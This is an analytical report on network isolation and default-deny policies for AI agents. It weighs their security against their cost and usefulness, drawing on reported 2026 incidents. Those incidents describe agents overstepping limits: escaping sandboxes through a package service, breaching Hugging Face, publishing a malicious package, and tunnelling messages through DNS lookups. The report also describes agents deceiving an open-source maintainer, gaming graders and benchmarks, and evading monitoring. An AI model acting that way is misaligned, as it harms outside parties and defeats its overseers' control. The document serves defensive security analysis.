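The model in the Trail of Bits test failed to escape from Firecracker, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't show what a later model, or the same one with more time, could do. The model did manage to freeze the host. That would be a nuisance on a developer's laptop, but on a server with thousands of microVMs it could interrupt the work of many unrelated customers. The test also doesn't show whether a provider's own servers, with their stricter configuration and monitoring, would freeze in the same way.

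Firecracker's own record became less reassuring in 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had previously worked on the basis that nobody had published a way to escape from it. Two flaws that might help an attacker do so then became public within three months:

- In January, Amazon's cloud division disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case a user escapes from the microVM, so this was a weakness in the backup.
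- In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the code that connects virtual devices to the guest. A user with administrator rights inside the microVM might be able to crash Firecracker or run code on the host. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS said that none of its own services was affected.

Neither disclosure included a demonstration of a complete escape, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none. But the April flaw shows how a small program can become more exposed as it develops. In 2020, Amazon Science cited the PCI bus, a standard way of connecting devices to a computer, as an example of what Firecracker left out. The flaw was in Firecracker's PCI code and affected versions from 1.13.0 onwards. Someone who chose Firecracker because of that description would have needed to check whether it still applied.

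The result of the August test is also limited by the skills of the model it used. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a specialised security model, in a programme for approved defenders, while most companies' agents run on general models. This difference is only partly reassuring, because the Hugging Face break-in involved a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Epoch AI counts at least three previously unknown flaws that the models used across the two companies' systems. A designer who expects to keep a system for several years should probably assume that ordinary agents will acquire the specialised model's skills.

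A skilled attacker inside a virtual machine is not a new threat to cloud providers, and Firecracker's design has always accounted for one. AI models let more customers deploy such an attacker, and at lower cost. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but the fixes protect only the systems where they are installed.

The products that companies buy to run their agents can fall well short of cloud practice in keeping their engines up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked which engine versions the products used in May 2026. E2B, a sandbox product for agents, is built on Firecracker. The default Firecracker version for customers who ran E2B on their own servers had not changed for 399 days, and it still lacked the fix for the April flaw at least 44 days after Firecracker's developers had released that fix. Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, had kept the same version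 of that engine for 471 days, while its developers released 12 newer ones, two of which fixed serious flaws.

gVisor's users were in a better position if they installed its regular releases. For the four most recent flaws that Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced, the repair had reached those releases between five and fifteen months before the flaw became public. An operator comparing sandboxes should therefore ask how quickly the seller installs repairs, as well as which engine is inside. With E2B's own cloud service the customer has to ask, because the version it runs isn't public.

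## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Between April and September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted on outside systems that nobody had meant them to touch. Unlike the model that the Trail of Bits engineer ordered to break out of its virtual machine, these agents went beyond their tasks without being ordered to. The incidents are therefore evidence of what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. The network rules differed between incidents, so we can roughly compare how well each arrangement worked.

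| Incident | Network access the agents were meant to have | Assumption that failed | Harm outside the laboratory | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Software packages through one internal service, and a controlled web cache for some tasks | The package service would only fetch packages | Break-in at Hugging Face, with private data, code and credentials taken | 11 days from the July escape |
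| Anthropic, from April | None | The test machines were offline | Break-ins at three organisations | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | The open internet | Agents would use it only to get tools | None found, though one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public project | About three days |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A search tool, but no open internet | Blocking web connections was enough | An outside chatbot received questions from the task | About 12 minutes |

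### One permitted service at OpenAI

The network policy that failed at OpenAI resembled the strict one for a developer's coding job. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in its own container, and the company controlled the network separately. Agents got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran inside its own network so that agents would not contact public registries directly. Artifactory itself could contact the internet.

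The incident began on 8 May, when a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory, a package service, fetch the files, and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking for someone to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

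OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew a credential that many workloads shared, and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

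On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine, gained full control of it and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection even though the isolation had failed, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and some of them searched Hugging Face for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they combined leaked credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production servers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level control of several clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because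 they expected the grader to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of the intruders' access to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. OpenAI staff connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

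Much of this history depends on OpenAI's own account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June, the most embarrassing part of the story for the company.

### An open connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

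The models did not need previously unknown security flaws. Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target that had the same name as a real company's website. When it had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

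Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

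Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed them. Anthropic first judged the cause closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it soon put more weight on the models' behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes it as citing both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. In a September assessment, Anthropic described the two problems as biased reasoning, meaning that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

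Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some also used link shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Several of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones.

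Anthropic's response was stricter than the harm might suggest. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations because limits inside the fetch tool failed. This is a clear case of an agent developer choosing to deny access, though only for internal tests.

### Open internet on purpose

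AISI gave its agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break containment to get online. It also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents ran inside virtual machines and never tried to break out of them.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, although it was used in only 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, used several invented identities to press one maintainer for approval, and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. One agent also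 left public offers of help for other agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found the offers and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI's general security monitoring detected this on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

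AISI's assumption that models with safety training would leave outsiders alone proved wrong. It had not instructed the agents to do so because the need for that instruction had not been clear. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

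An allowlist would have helped here, but perhaps only partly. It could have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that an agent used to send messages to real people. But an allowlist that let agents download hacking tools would very likely have included GitHub, where the attempt on the open-source project took place.

### A message through name lookups

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had the harmless task of identifying a blog post's author from a few clues. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI stoppt erneut*, reports that the search tool supplied with the task found nothing useful, so the agent tried to query Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly, but a proxy blocked it. The agent then reached a public chatbot by putting its questions into domain name lookups.

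According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent tested the channel by asking for the capital of France, got "Paris" back, and then asked about the people in its task. About 12 minutes after the first reply from outside, OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alert, and three minutes later a person was looking at it. The system should then have stopped the training run automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether the run had stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

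OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other use of them with tools, in its second pause in less than three months. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The later review found earlier attempts to use the same route, and the monitors had rated some of them as less serious than they were. OpenAI had a separate system for detecting suspicious name lookups, but had excluded this training environment from it.

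### Skipped basics or flaws nobody could have known

One reading of these incidents is that the laboratories neglected ordinary security. Green faults OpenAI for doing nothing when a team saw the message board in May, and for rebuilding Artifactory in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's report confirms that on 19 July agents used a published kernel flaw to take over the machine that ran an Artifactory container. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the firm ProCircular argues that OpenAI should have physically separated its test environment from the public internet. The shared credential, the ignored alert, the untested connection at Anthropic and the automatic stop that failed also fit this reading. None of them required an unusual attacker, and most were faults that a security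 auditor would already have objected to in 2009.

The competing reading is that a capable agent will find flaws in whatever remains permitted, however well secured the rest is. Rob Whiteley, chief executive of the software company Coder, told the same outlet that security teams had been warning for a year that an agent would find "a path nobody designed for". The events of early July are the best evidence for this. After discovering the compromise, OpenAI properly took several ordinary measures, including closing the routes it knew about and withdrawing the shared credential, but agents had got out again less than two days after the rebuild. Over the following days they found more unknown flaws in the same product. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The evidence for that conclusion is good, although the conclusion also suits OpenAI because it helps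 explain why the company's controls failed.

Green describes himself as refereeing other people's arguments, and his account of the OpenAI case includes points that support both sides. He says the agents got out through a chain of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and he harshly criticizes the company's response. The two readings are partly compatible, because a system can have both unknown flaws and careless owners, but they have different implications for spending. If the basics were the problem, a company should patch, test and answer its alerts, and its existing design may be adequate, whereas it needs a different design if the agents would have got out anyway.

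Ordinary precautions could have prevented the Anthropic break-ins. One attempted connection from the test machines would have shown that they were online. Sophos concludes that operators should assume an agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved that it can't. This may be the year's most useful lesson for companies that already believe their agents are offline, and applying it takes almost no effort.

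The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have prevented the July break-in, or at least delayed it. Patching alone would not have, because the agents got onto the internet through unpublished flaws. OpenAI had denied them a direct connection, but they depended on Artifactory, which needed to contact package registries and had been left with broad outgoing access. The agents used it to reach a public bug tracker and a website screenshot service. A default-deny rule on Artifactory's own outgoing traffic, another old-fashioned precaution, could have blocked both connections even with the flaws still in place.

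The incident is a reason not to trust a single permitted path, but it is a poor argument against denying access by default, because the rule didn't go far enough. Afterward, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment, required microVMs, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Its new rules forbid high-risk workloads from connecting to the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service for specific jobs. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so an agent that defeats the sandbox still has to get past the controls in the infrastructure.

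The September incident is evidence against the view that basic precautions are enough. Docker's sandboxes already guard against data leaving through name lookups, so in that sense OpenAI missed another basic precaution. It did so about a month after a major security effort, when the whole company had reason to look for ways an agent could get out. If a rich laboratory focused on the problem can't take every ordinary precaution, most companies won't either. Agents that try one route after another are well suited to finding whatever gap remains.

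### What the restrictions achieved

Restrictions slowed the agents at OpenAI at first, while those at Anthropic had no barrier to get through. At OpenAI, five weeks passed between 20 April, when an agent wrote the first stray file to Artifactory, and the first request an agent sent to the internet through it. By July the delay had shrunk to less than two days. OpenAI's explanation is that the model mainly responsible had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet existed, and the company found cases in which training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. An agent from a finished product would not have had that practice on its owner's network.

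Restricted networks also made misbehaviour easier to see. OpenAI's agents set off an alarm by scanning the internal network, then crashed a server. At AISI, an agent triggered an alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On Anthropic's open machines, the misbehaviour consisted of ordinary web traffic to ordinary websites, and nobody noticed it for months. The three organisations also monitored their agents differently, so the network rules don't fully explain the difference in detection. But an unexpected connection stands out when only a handful are legitimate, so default-deny helps expose misbehaviour even when it fails to block it.

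An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which scans the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is generous because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. The September incident was a fairer test because nobody knew beforehand what the monitor would need to catch. Detection took minutes, compared with 11 days in July, but then the stop mechanism failed. OpenAI's August rules expected responders to pause a run within 30 minutes if they couldn't rule out a serious problem. The actual delay was about two and a half hours. In that time, July's agents would have got a fair part of the way from one server to several clusters.

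### From hacking tests to office work

These results don't apply directly to an assistant that books meetings. Most of the serious incidents happened in tests that told a model to break into something, with the usual filters switched off. ExploitGym was also extremely hard. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also worked for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. When OpenAI repeated such tests with the instructions and software that its customers get, attacks on outside infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer.

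The incident rates vary just as widely. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs differed in task, model and network access, so neither rate can be used to predict how often incidents would happen in an office. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it saw no clear sign of it outside testing. The true rates could be higher if some cases went undetected. Green notes that outside investigators are still finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

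Yet several of the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet, and another was looking for a blogger's name. In another case, reported by Infosecurity Magazine and confirmed by OpenAI in September, agents on a web research task used a little-known German wiki as a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts. The spreadsheet and blogger agents, like those stuck on ExploitGym, couldn't get something they needed by the permitted route and started looking for another. At AISI, some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise appear unsolvable within its limits, but others misbehaved with correct instructions.

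This complicates the case for default-deny, because a strict network policy creates such dead ends. In a company that blocks most sites, spreadsheets will often link to blocked ones. The remedy is probably to give the agent a way to report the obstacle and either get access or stop, rather than to loosen the policy. OpenAI now trains its models for this by rewarding them when they recognise a broken task and ask for clarification. Accurate prompts may also help, since Anthropic suspects that its models might have behaved differently if the prompt hadn't wrongly told them they were offline.

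Unlike malware, some OpenAI agents showed scruples. Some read the message board and refused to join in, and one wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code there, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. However, OpenAI could not have known in advance which of its agents would refuse.

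## What denying access costs in usefulness and money

An agent without a network connection is less useful on every job that needs one, while break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are rare. Critics of default-deny argue from this imbalance that a cut-off agent is hardly worth having, that users will remove any restriction that gets in their way, and that the company pays for machines and staff time even if no attack ever comes. Anthropic, which sells agents, supports part of this argument. As agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, not using them means giving up more, and Anthropic thinks this strongly favours adoption, as long as developers can make the products safe.

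### What is left of each kind of job

The loss depends mostly on what the agent is for.

| Kind of job | Example | What is left with no connection except to the model | What a short allowlist restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure computation | Summarising a contract, cleaning up a spreadsheet | Nearly everything | Little, because little was missing |
| Coding with packages | Upgrading a package and fixing the tests | Editing and testing, if someone has installed the packages beforehand | Nearly everything except looking things up |
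| Web research | Comparing suppliers' current prices | Reading pages that a person has saved | Only the sites that someone thought of in advance |
| Acting in a user's accounts | Sending mail, booking meetings | Drafts for a person to send | Most of the job, and most of the harm the agent could do there |

Benchmarks suggest that the first two kinds cover a lot of work. *SQBench* (2026), a test of production-style tasks, switches the network off for 196 of its 220 tasks. The other 24 need retrieval or up-to-date facts. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a desktop computer, three reviewers checked 369 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. All three agreed that 295 (80%) did not require the agent to use a live public service.

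These shares probably make default-deny look less limiting than it is. Live websites change, and benchmark designers want a task to give the same result every time, so they have a reason to leave web tasks out. Some of the 295 tasks are also not strictly offline, because they use a website the benchmark's designers control or files downloaded during setup.

The shares also don't show how much worse an agent does without web access. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 run the same agent with and without the web. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems that need more than a local bug fix, such as those requiring knowledge of another project or a scientific field. Each model used the same software with and without tools for searching the web and reading pages, and the tests blocked pages that would reveal the original solution. With the tools,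 seven models improved by 0.3 to 2.6 points out of 100, and one lost 0.7. Of the 32 pairings of a model with a type of problem, 20 improved and ten got worse. In one failure, an agent relied on assumptions about a newer version of a web framework than the project used, so its code didn't fit.

The same study found a larger effect with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 48.5 with the standard prompt and 56.7 with one that told it to search while coding. The gain was 19.4 points on problems from scientific fields but only 0.1 on building a project from a written specification. Codex could search under both prompts and searched about 2.8 times as often under the second, so the result doesn't show how it would do without search.

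Newer models can lose more of their benchmark score when access is restricted. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran two bug-fixing benchmarks for Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The stricter version denied all network access except to package registries and hid each project's later history. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. The later Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

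Much of that drop came from agents no longer being able to cheat. These benchmarks use real bugs that developers fixed long ago, and an audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the published fix. Part of the drop would still be a real loss to a company, because a good developer would also look for a published fix in ordinary work. But most bugs in a company's private code have no published fix, so the drops of 14 and 21 points are probably closer to the top of the range than to a typical loss for an agent that can still reach its package registries.

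The requests that cut-off agents attempt are another indication of what they lose. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had agents write software documentation with no connection except to the model provider. They then reviewed 683 runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable result. Agents made blocked requests in 73 runs, but in 63 of these they were trying to install packages, run a formatter or do something else that a correct answer didn't require. In only ten runs, or 1.5% of those reviewed, the agent was looking for outside evidence that the answer needed. The true share in ordinary work may be higher, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on information outside the public project, and an agent that expects no connection may never try one.

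Coding agents can work even with all network access blocked if someone prepares the machine first. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running a bug-fixing benchmark with no network and every package already installed. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a looser setup where agents could install packages but could not search the web or fetch outside files. Claude Code resolved software conflicts in that setup without being told how. Preparing a machine for every task is practical for a benchmark with a fixed list of problems, but a developer whose needs change often would more likely want the package registry on the allowlist.

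Denying access makes an agent much less useful for web research, as critics argue, because a person who has to find and save every page has already done much of the work. For work in a user's accounts, the loss depends on the task. An agent without access can still draft an email reply, which may save most of the effort because reading a reply takes less time than writing one. Scheduling a meeting for six people, however, requires access to their calendars.

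Anthropic's experience supports the critics in a more general way. Of its three main agent products, the code-running feature of claude.ai can do the least damage, because it runs on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts for one session. The company says Claude can also do very little there, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's files. An agent could have a lasting workspace and access to the user's files with its network closed, so this is stronger evidence that isolation limits usefulness than that blocking connections does.

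### Restrictions that people switch off

A restriction protects nobody once the user has turned it off. van den Hoven (2026) points out in *The Risks of Unprotected Agents and How to Mitigate Them* that every major coding agent lets users turn off its approval requests. Users call this "YOLO mode", and van den Hoven, an engineer at a consultancy, thinks it has become the default among serious users. In *Agentics*, the author, a developer, admits to working this way after getting sick of pressing Enter every 30 seconds, despite thinking it a terrible idea. In a survey of developers in *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), 64 used automatic approval. Most knew of the risks, and an overwhelming majority said they would keep using it.

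Other users keep the restrictions but loosen them. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 21.3% of them, the agent could use curl, a common tool for downloading and uploading, with any address without asking. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything. This is partly because Claude Code offers to remember a permission when a user keeps approving similar commands, and the remembered rule has to be broad enough to match the next, slightly different command.

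Restricting access can also burden users with more approval prompts. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* explains why a setting that limited the agent to listed sites kept prompting for approval. The model requested network access without knowing which sites were on the list, and Cursor treated every such request as going beyond the policy. The "Allow All" setting never prompted for approval, so users who chose the safer option were interrupted more and had a daily reason to switch.

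This evidence is strong for approval requests but weaker for closed networks. Developers who publish their settings files may be less careful than others, and a sandbox could still block a connection that the settings file allows. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies widen a network allowlist until it protects very little. Still, people who switch off one irritating safeguard would probably treat the next one similarly.

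A company can respond by setting some limits that users cannot turn off. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends keeping a minimum set of safety rules in force even when a user turns off approvals in a YOLO mode. NVIDIA suggests asking about unfamiliar connections by default and adding a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that employees cannot override. Anthropic went furthest in the first version of Claude Cowork, which let no component outside the virtual machine grant an exception, because the company did not expect office workers to judge technical commands.

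Such a floor works only on machines that the company manages. An employee who finds the official agent useless can run another one on a personal laptop, where the company has no rules. Van den Hoven warns more generally that too much friction leads to workarounds. So a limit that people cannot remove must still let them do their jobs.

### What a firm boundary makes possible

Denying network access by default can remove more interruptions than it causes, which is the best reply to the complaint about friction. Permission requests in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox, first described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), that confined its writing to the project folder and denied network access by default. Commands that stay within those limits can run without the user's approval. Because people quickly stop reading permission requests, they may also pay more attention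 to the ones that remain.

Cursor adopted the same design after its users' lists of approved commands grew too broad. Some had approved a whole command shell, or harmless-looking tools such as find, which can start other programs. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* post explains that the company chose to let commands run automatically in a sandbox with no network access rather than build more detailed lists. In February 2026 Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

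Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and both count interruptions rather than how much work the agents finished. An agent that gives up on a blocked download without telling anyone also causes no interruption.

The design seems to match how experienced users like to work. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They let it run and step in when it goes wrong, and a boundary limits what it can do before they notice.

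The boundary reduces approval requests least for jobs that keep needing new sites, because the user or auto mode's classifier must still approve each new domain. A coding agent may need the same three domains for months, but a research agent could need thirty in an hour, so it would still produce the frequent requests that the boundary was meant to prevent.

### Machines, upkeep and lost visibility

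Computing power is probably the smallest cost, since a microVM uses little extra memory and starts in about a tenth of a second. Delays can add up if an operator starts a fresh environment for every command. By Wang and Zheng's figures, an agent that issues 30 commands a minute would spend nine seconds of each minute waiting for Docker containers, but less than a fifth of a second waiting for their own lightweight sandbox. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of the delay. *Harness Engineering* describes the cost of building a sandbox as tolerable for developers who reuse the tools already in the operating system. Van den Hoven writes that renting sandboxes from a cloud service adds fees, delay and dependence on the vendor, and he thinks most developers can get most of the benefit from a local microVM with a credential proxy.

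Labour is harder to price, and published figures are scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates what a large installation has to maintain. Each sandbox has a component that inspects its traffic, and a shared service carries permitted traffic out. The installation also runs caches, internal copies of package registries, and logs that trace each request to its sandbox. To read encrypted traffic, the designers had to install their own certificate in several places and configure the common package managers to accept it. Any of these parts can break when something else changes.

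Someone then has to investigate the breakages. On Cursor's forum, one user complained that an update had stopped agents from reaching a database on a remote server. According to another exchange, an administrator's list of permitted sites replaces Cursor's default list rather than adding to it, so an administrator who adds one internal site without copying the defaults cuts off all the default sites. Threads from May 2026 describe failed name lookups inside the sandbox, trouble with a search tool, and a sandbox that would not start with a common command shell on a new version of macOS. These threads don't establish how common such faults are, but they show that an agent can fail to connect for many reasons besides a deliberate rule.

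akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, a long survey by a security engineer, calls the whole field "exhausting". It quotes an OpenAI developer who answered the criticism of his company after the Hugging Face break-in by arguing that "just put it in a sandbox" is much harder than it sounds when training models. The survey itself distinguishes between users. Ready-made products may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine, while tests of hacking ability need an entire system of controls, able to process millions of signals as they arrive. Most companies are in the first group, so OpenAI's difficulties are a poor guide to their costs.

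Isolating an agent can also hide its activity from a company's existing defences. Many businesses install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors staff computers for signs of an intruder. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the monitoring software out, so all of Cowork's activity appeared as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring, and advises anyone building a similar product to plan for the question early.

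Monitoring software on the host can lose sight of what the agent does, which is a serious cost, but the virtual machine causes this, not the rule blocking network access. An operating-system sandbox can block connections while its programs remain ordinary processes on the host, where monitoring software can generally see them. A proxy outside the virtual machine can still record every attempted connection as it happens, but not what the agent does to the files inside.

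Practical problems can also lead developers to move parts of an agent out of isolation. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local tool servers, add-on programs that connect the agent to other software, inside the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some could not work because they needed a database running on the user's computer. Anthropic moved the servers outside the virtual machine and let administrators decide which ones to permit.

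### A break-even rule

An operator can set these costs against the risk with a short calculation. Denying access pays when

p·r·L > q·v + c

The left side is the average loss avoided per task, where p is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful outbound act during a task, r is the share of such acts that the policy blocks, and L is the loss from one that succeeds. The right side is the average cost per task, where q is the share of tasks that the agent can no longer finish, v is the value of a finished task, and c is the cost per task of running the policy.

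The following example uses invented values. An agent attempts a harmful act once in 10,000 tasks (p = 0.0001), a finished task is worth $50, and either policy costs $1 per task to run.

| | Block everything | Short allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful acts blocked (r) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of tasks lost (q) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cost per task (q·v + c) | $11 | $2 |
| Harmful acts blocked per million tasks | 90 | 80 |
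| Policy beats an open network if one act costs more than (L) | about $122,000 | $25,000 |

The allowlist blocks fewer harmful acts because, as Anthropic warns, any setup that allows outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read. But it becomes worthwhile when the potential loss is only about a fifth as large, because it rules out so few tasks.

Over a million tasks, blocking everything stops ten more harmful acts than the allowlist and costs $9 million more, so it is the better choice only if one act would cost more than $900,000. The allowlist is cheapest if an act would cost between $25,000 and $900,000, and an open network is cheapest below $25,000. On these numbers, the critics' complaint about lost usefulness is a good argument against a total block for most companies but a weak one against a short allowlist.

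The result depends heavily on the type of job. For an agent that only summarises contracts and loses no tasks, a total block saves money once L exceeds about $11,000. For a research agent that could finish nothing offline, the threshold is about $567,000. The formula also assumes that a blocked task loses its whole value. If a colleague can approve the missing site within a minute, the company loses a minute's work instead of $50, so a quick way to request access makes a strict policy much cheaper.

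The cost c can be negative. Suppose a task used to produce 20 permission requests, each taking five seconds of a developer's time, and a sandbox removes 84% of them. That saves 84 seconds, worth $1.40 at $60 an hour, which is more than the $1 the policy costs. The allowlist would then pay for itself once L exceeded $7,500. A developer who had already switched off the requests would save nothing.

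Of the other quantities, q is the easiest to measure. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, though it was designed to catch malicious instructions hidden in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The system runs a task with all the permissions a file requests, then again with one removed. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. In the trial, the system caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. A company could likewise rerun a sample of its own past tasks without network access and count the failures. Longer jobs would cost more, and because an agent's results vary from run to run, the company would need to repeat each task a few times before attributing a failure to the missing access.

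The chance of a harmful act, p, is much harder to estimate. The laboratories' incident rates from 2026 offer little guidance, because they vary widely and come from tests of hacking. If p were ten times lower than in the example, the allowlist would save money only when more than $250,000 was at stake. If p were ten times higher, that threshold would fall to $2,500. An operator who can't estimate p can instead calculate how high it must be for the allowlist to save money. With $1 million at stake, the agent would have to attempt a harmful act more than once in 400,000 tasks. Many people who couldn't name a value for p might still be willing to say whether it is above or below that rate.

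The rule also uses averages, so it treats one loss of $10 million the same as a thousand losses of $10,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the single large loss has good reason to pay for more protection than the rule recommends.

### Losses that fall on other people

The operator chooses L, and will permit too much if it counts only its own losses. An agent with an open connection can hurt people who have no dealings with the company that runs it, as Hugging Face found. It can do so without breaking into anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that agents can harm outside systems simply by sending too many requests.

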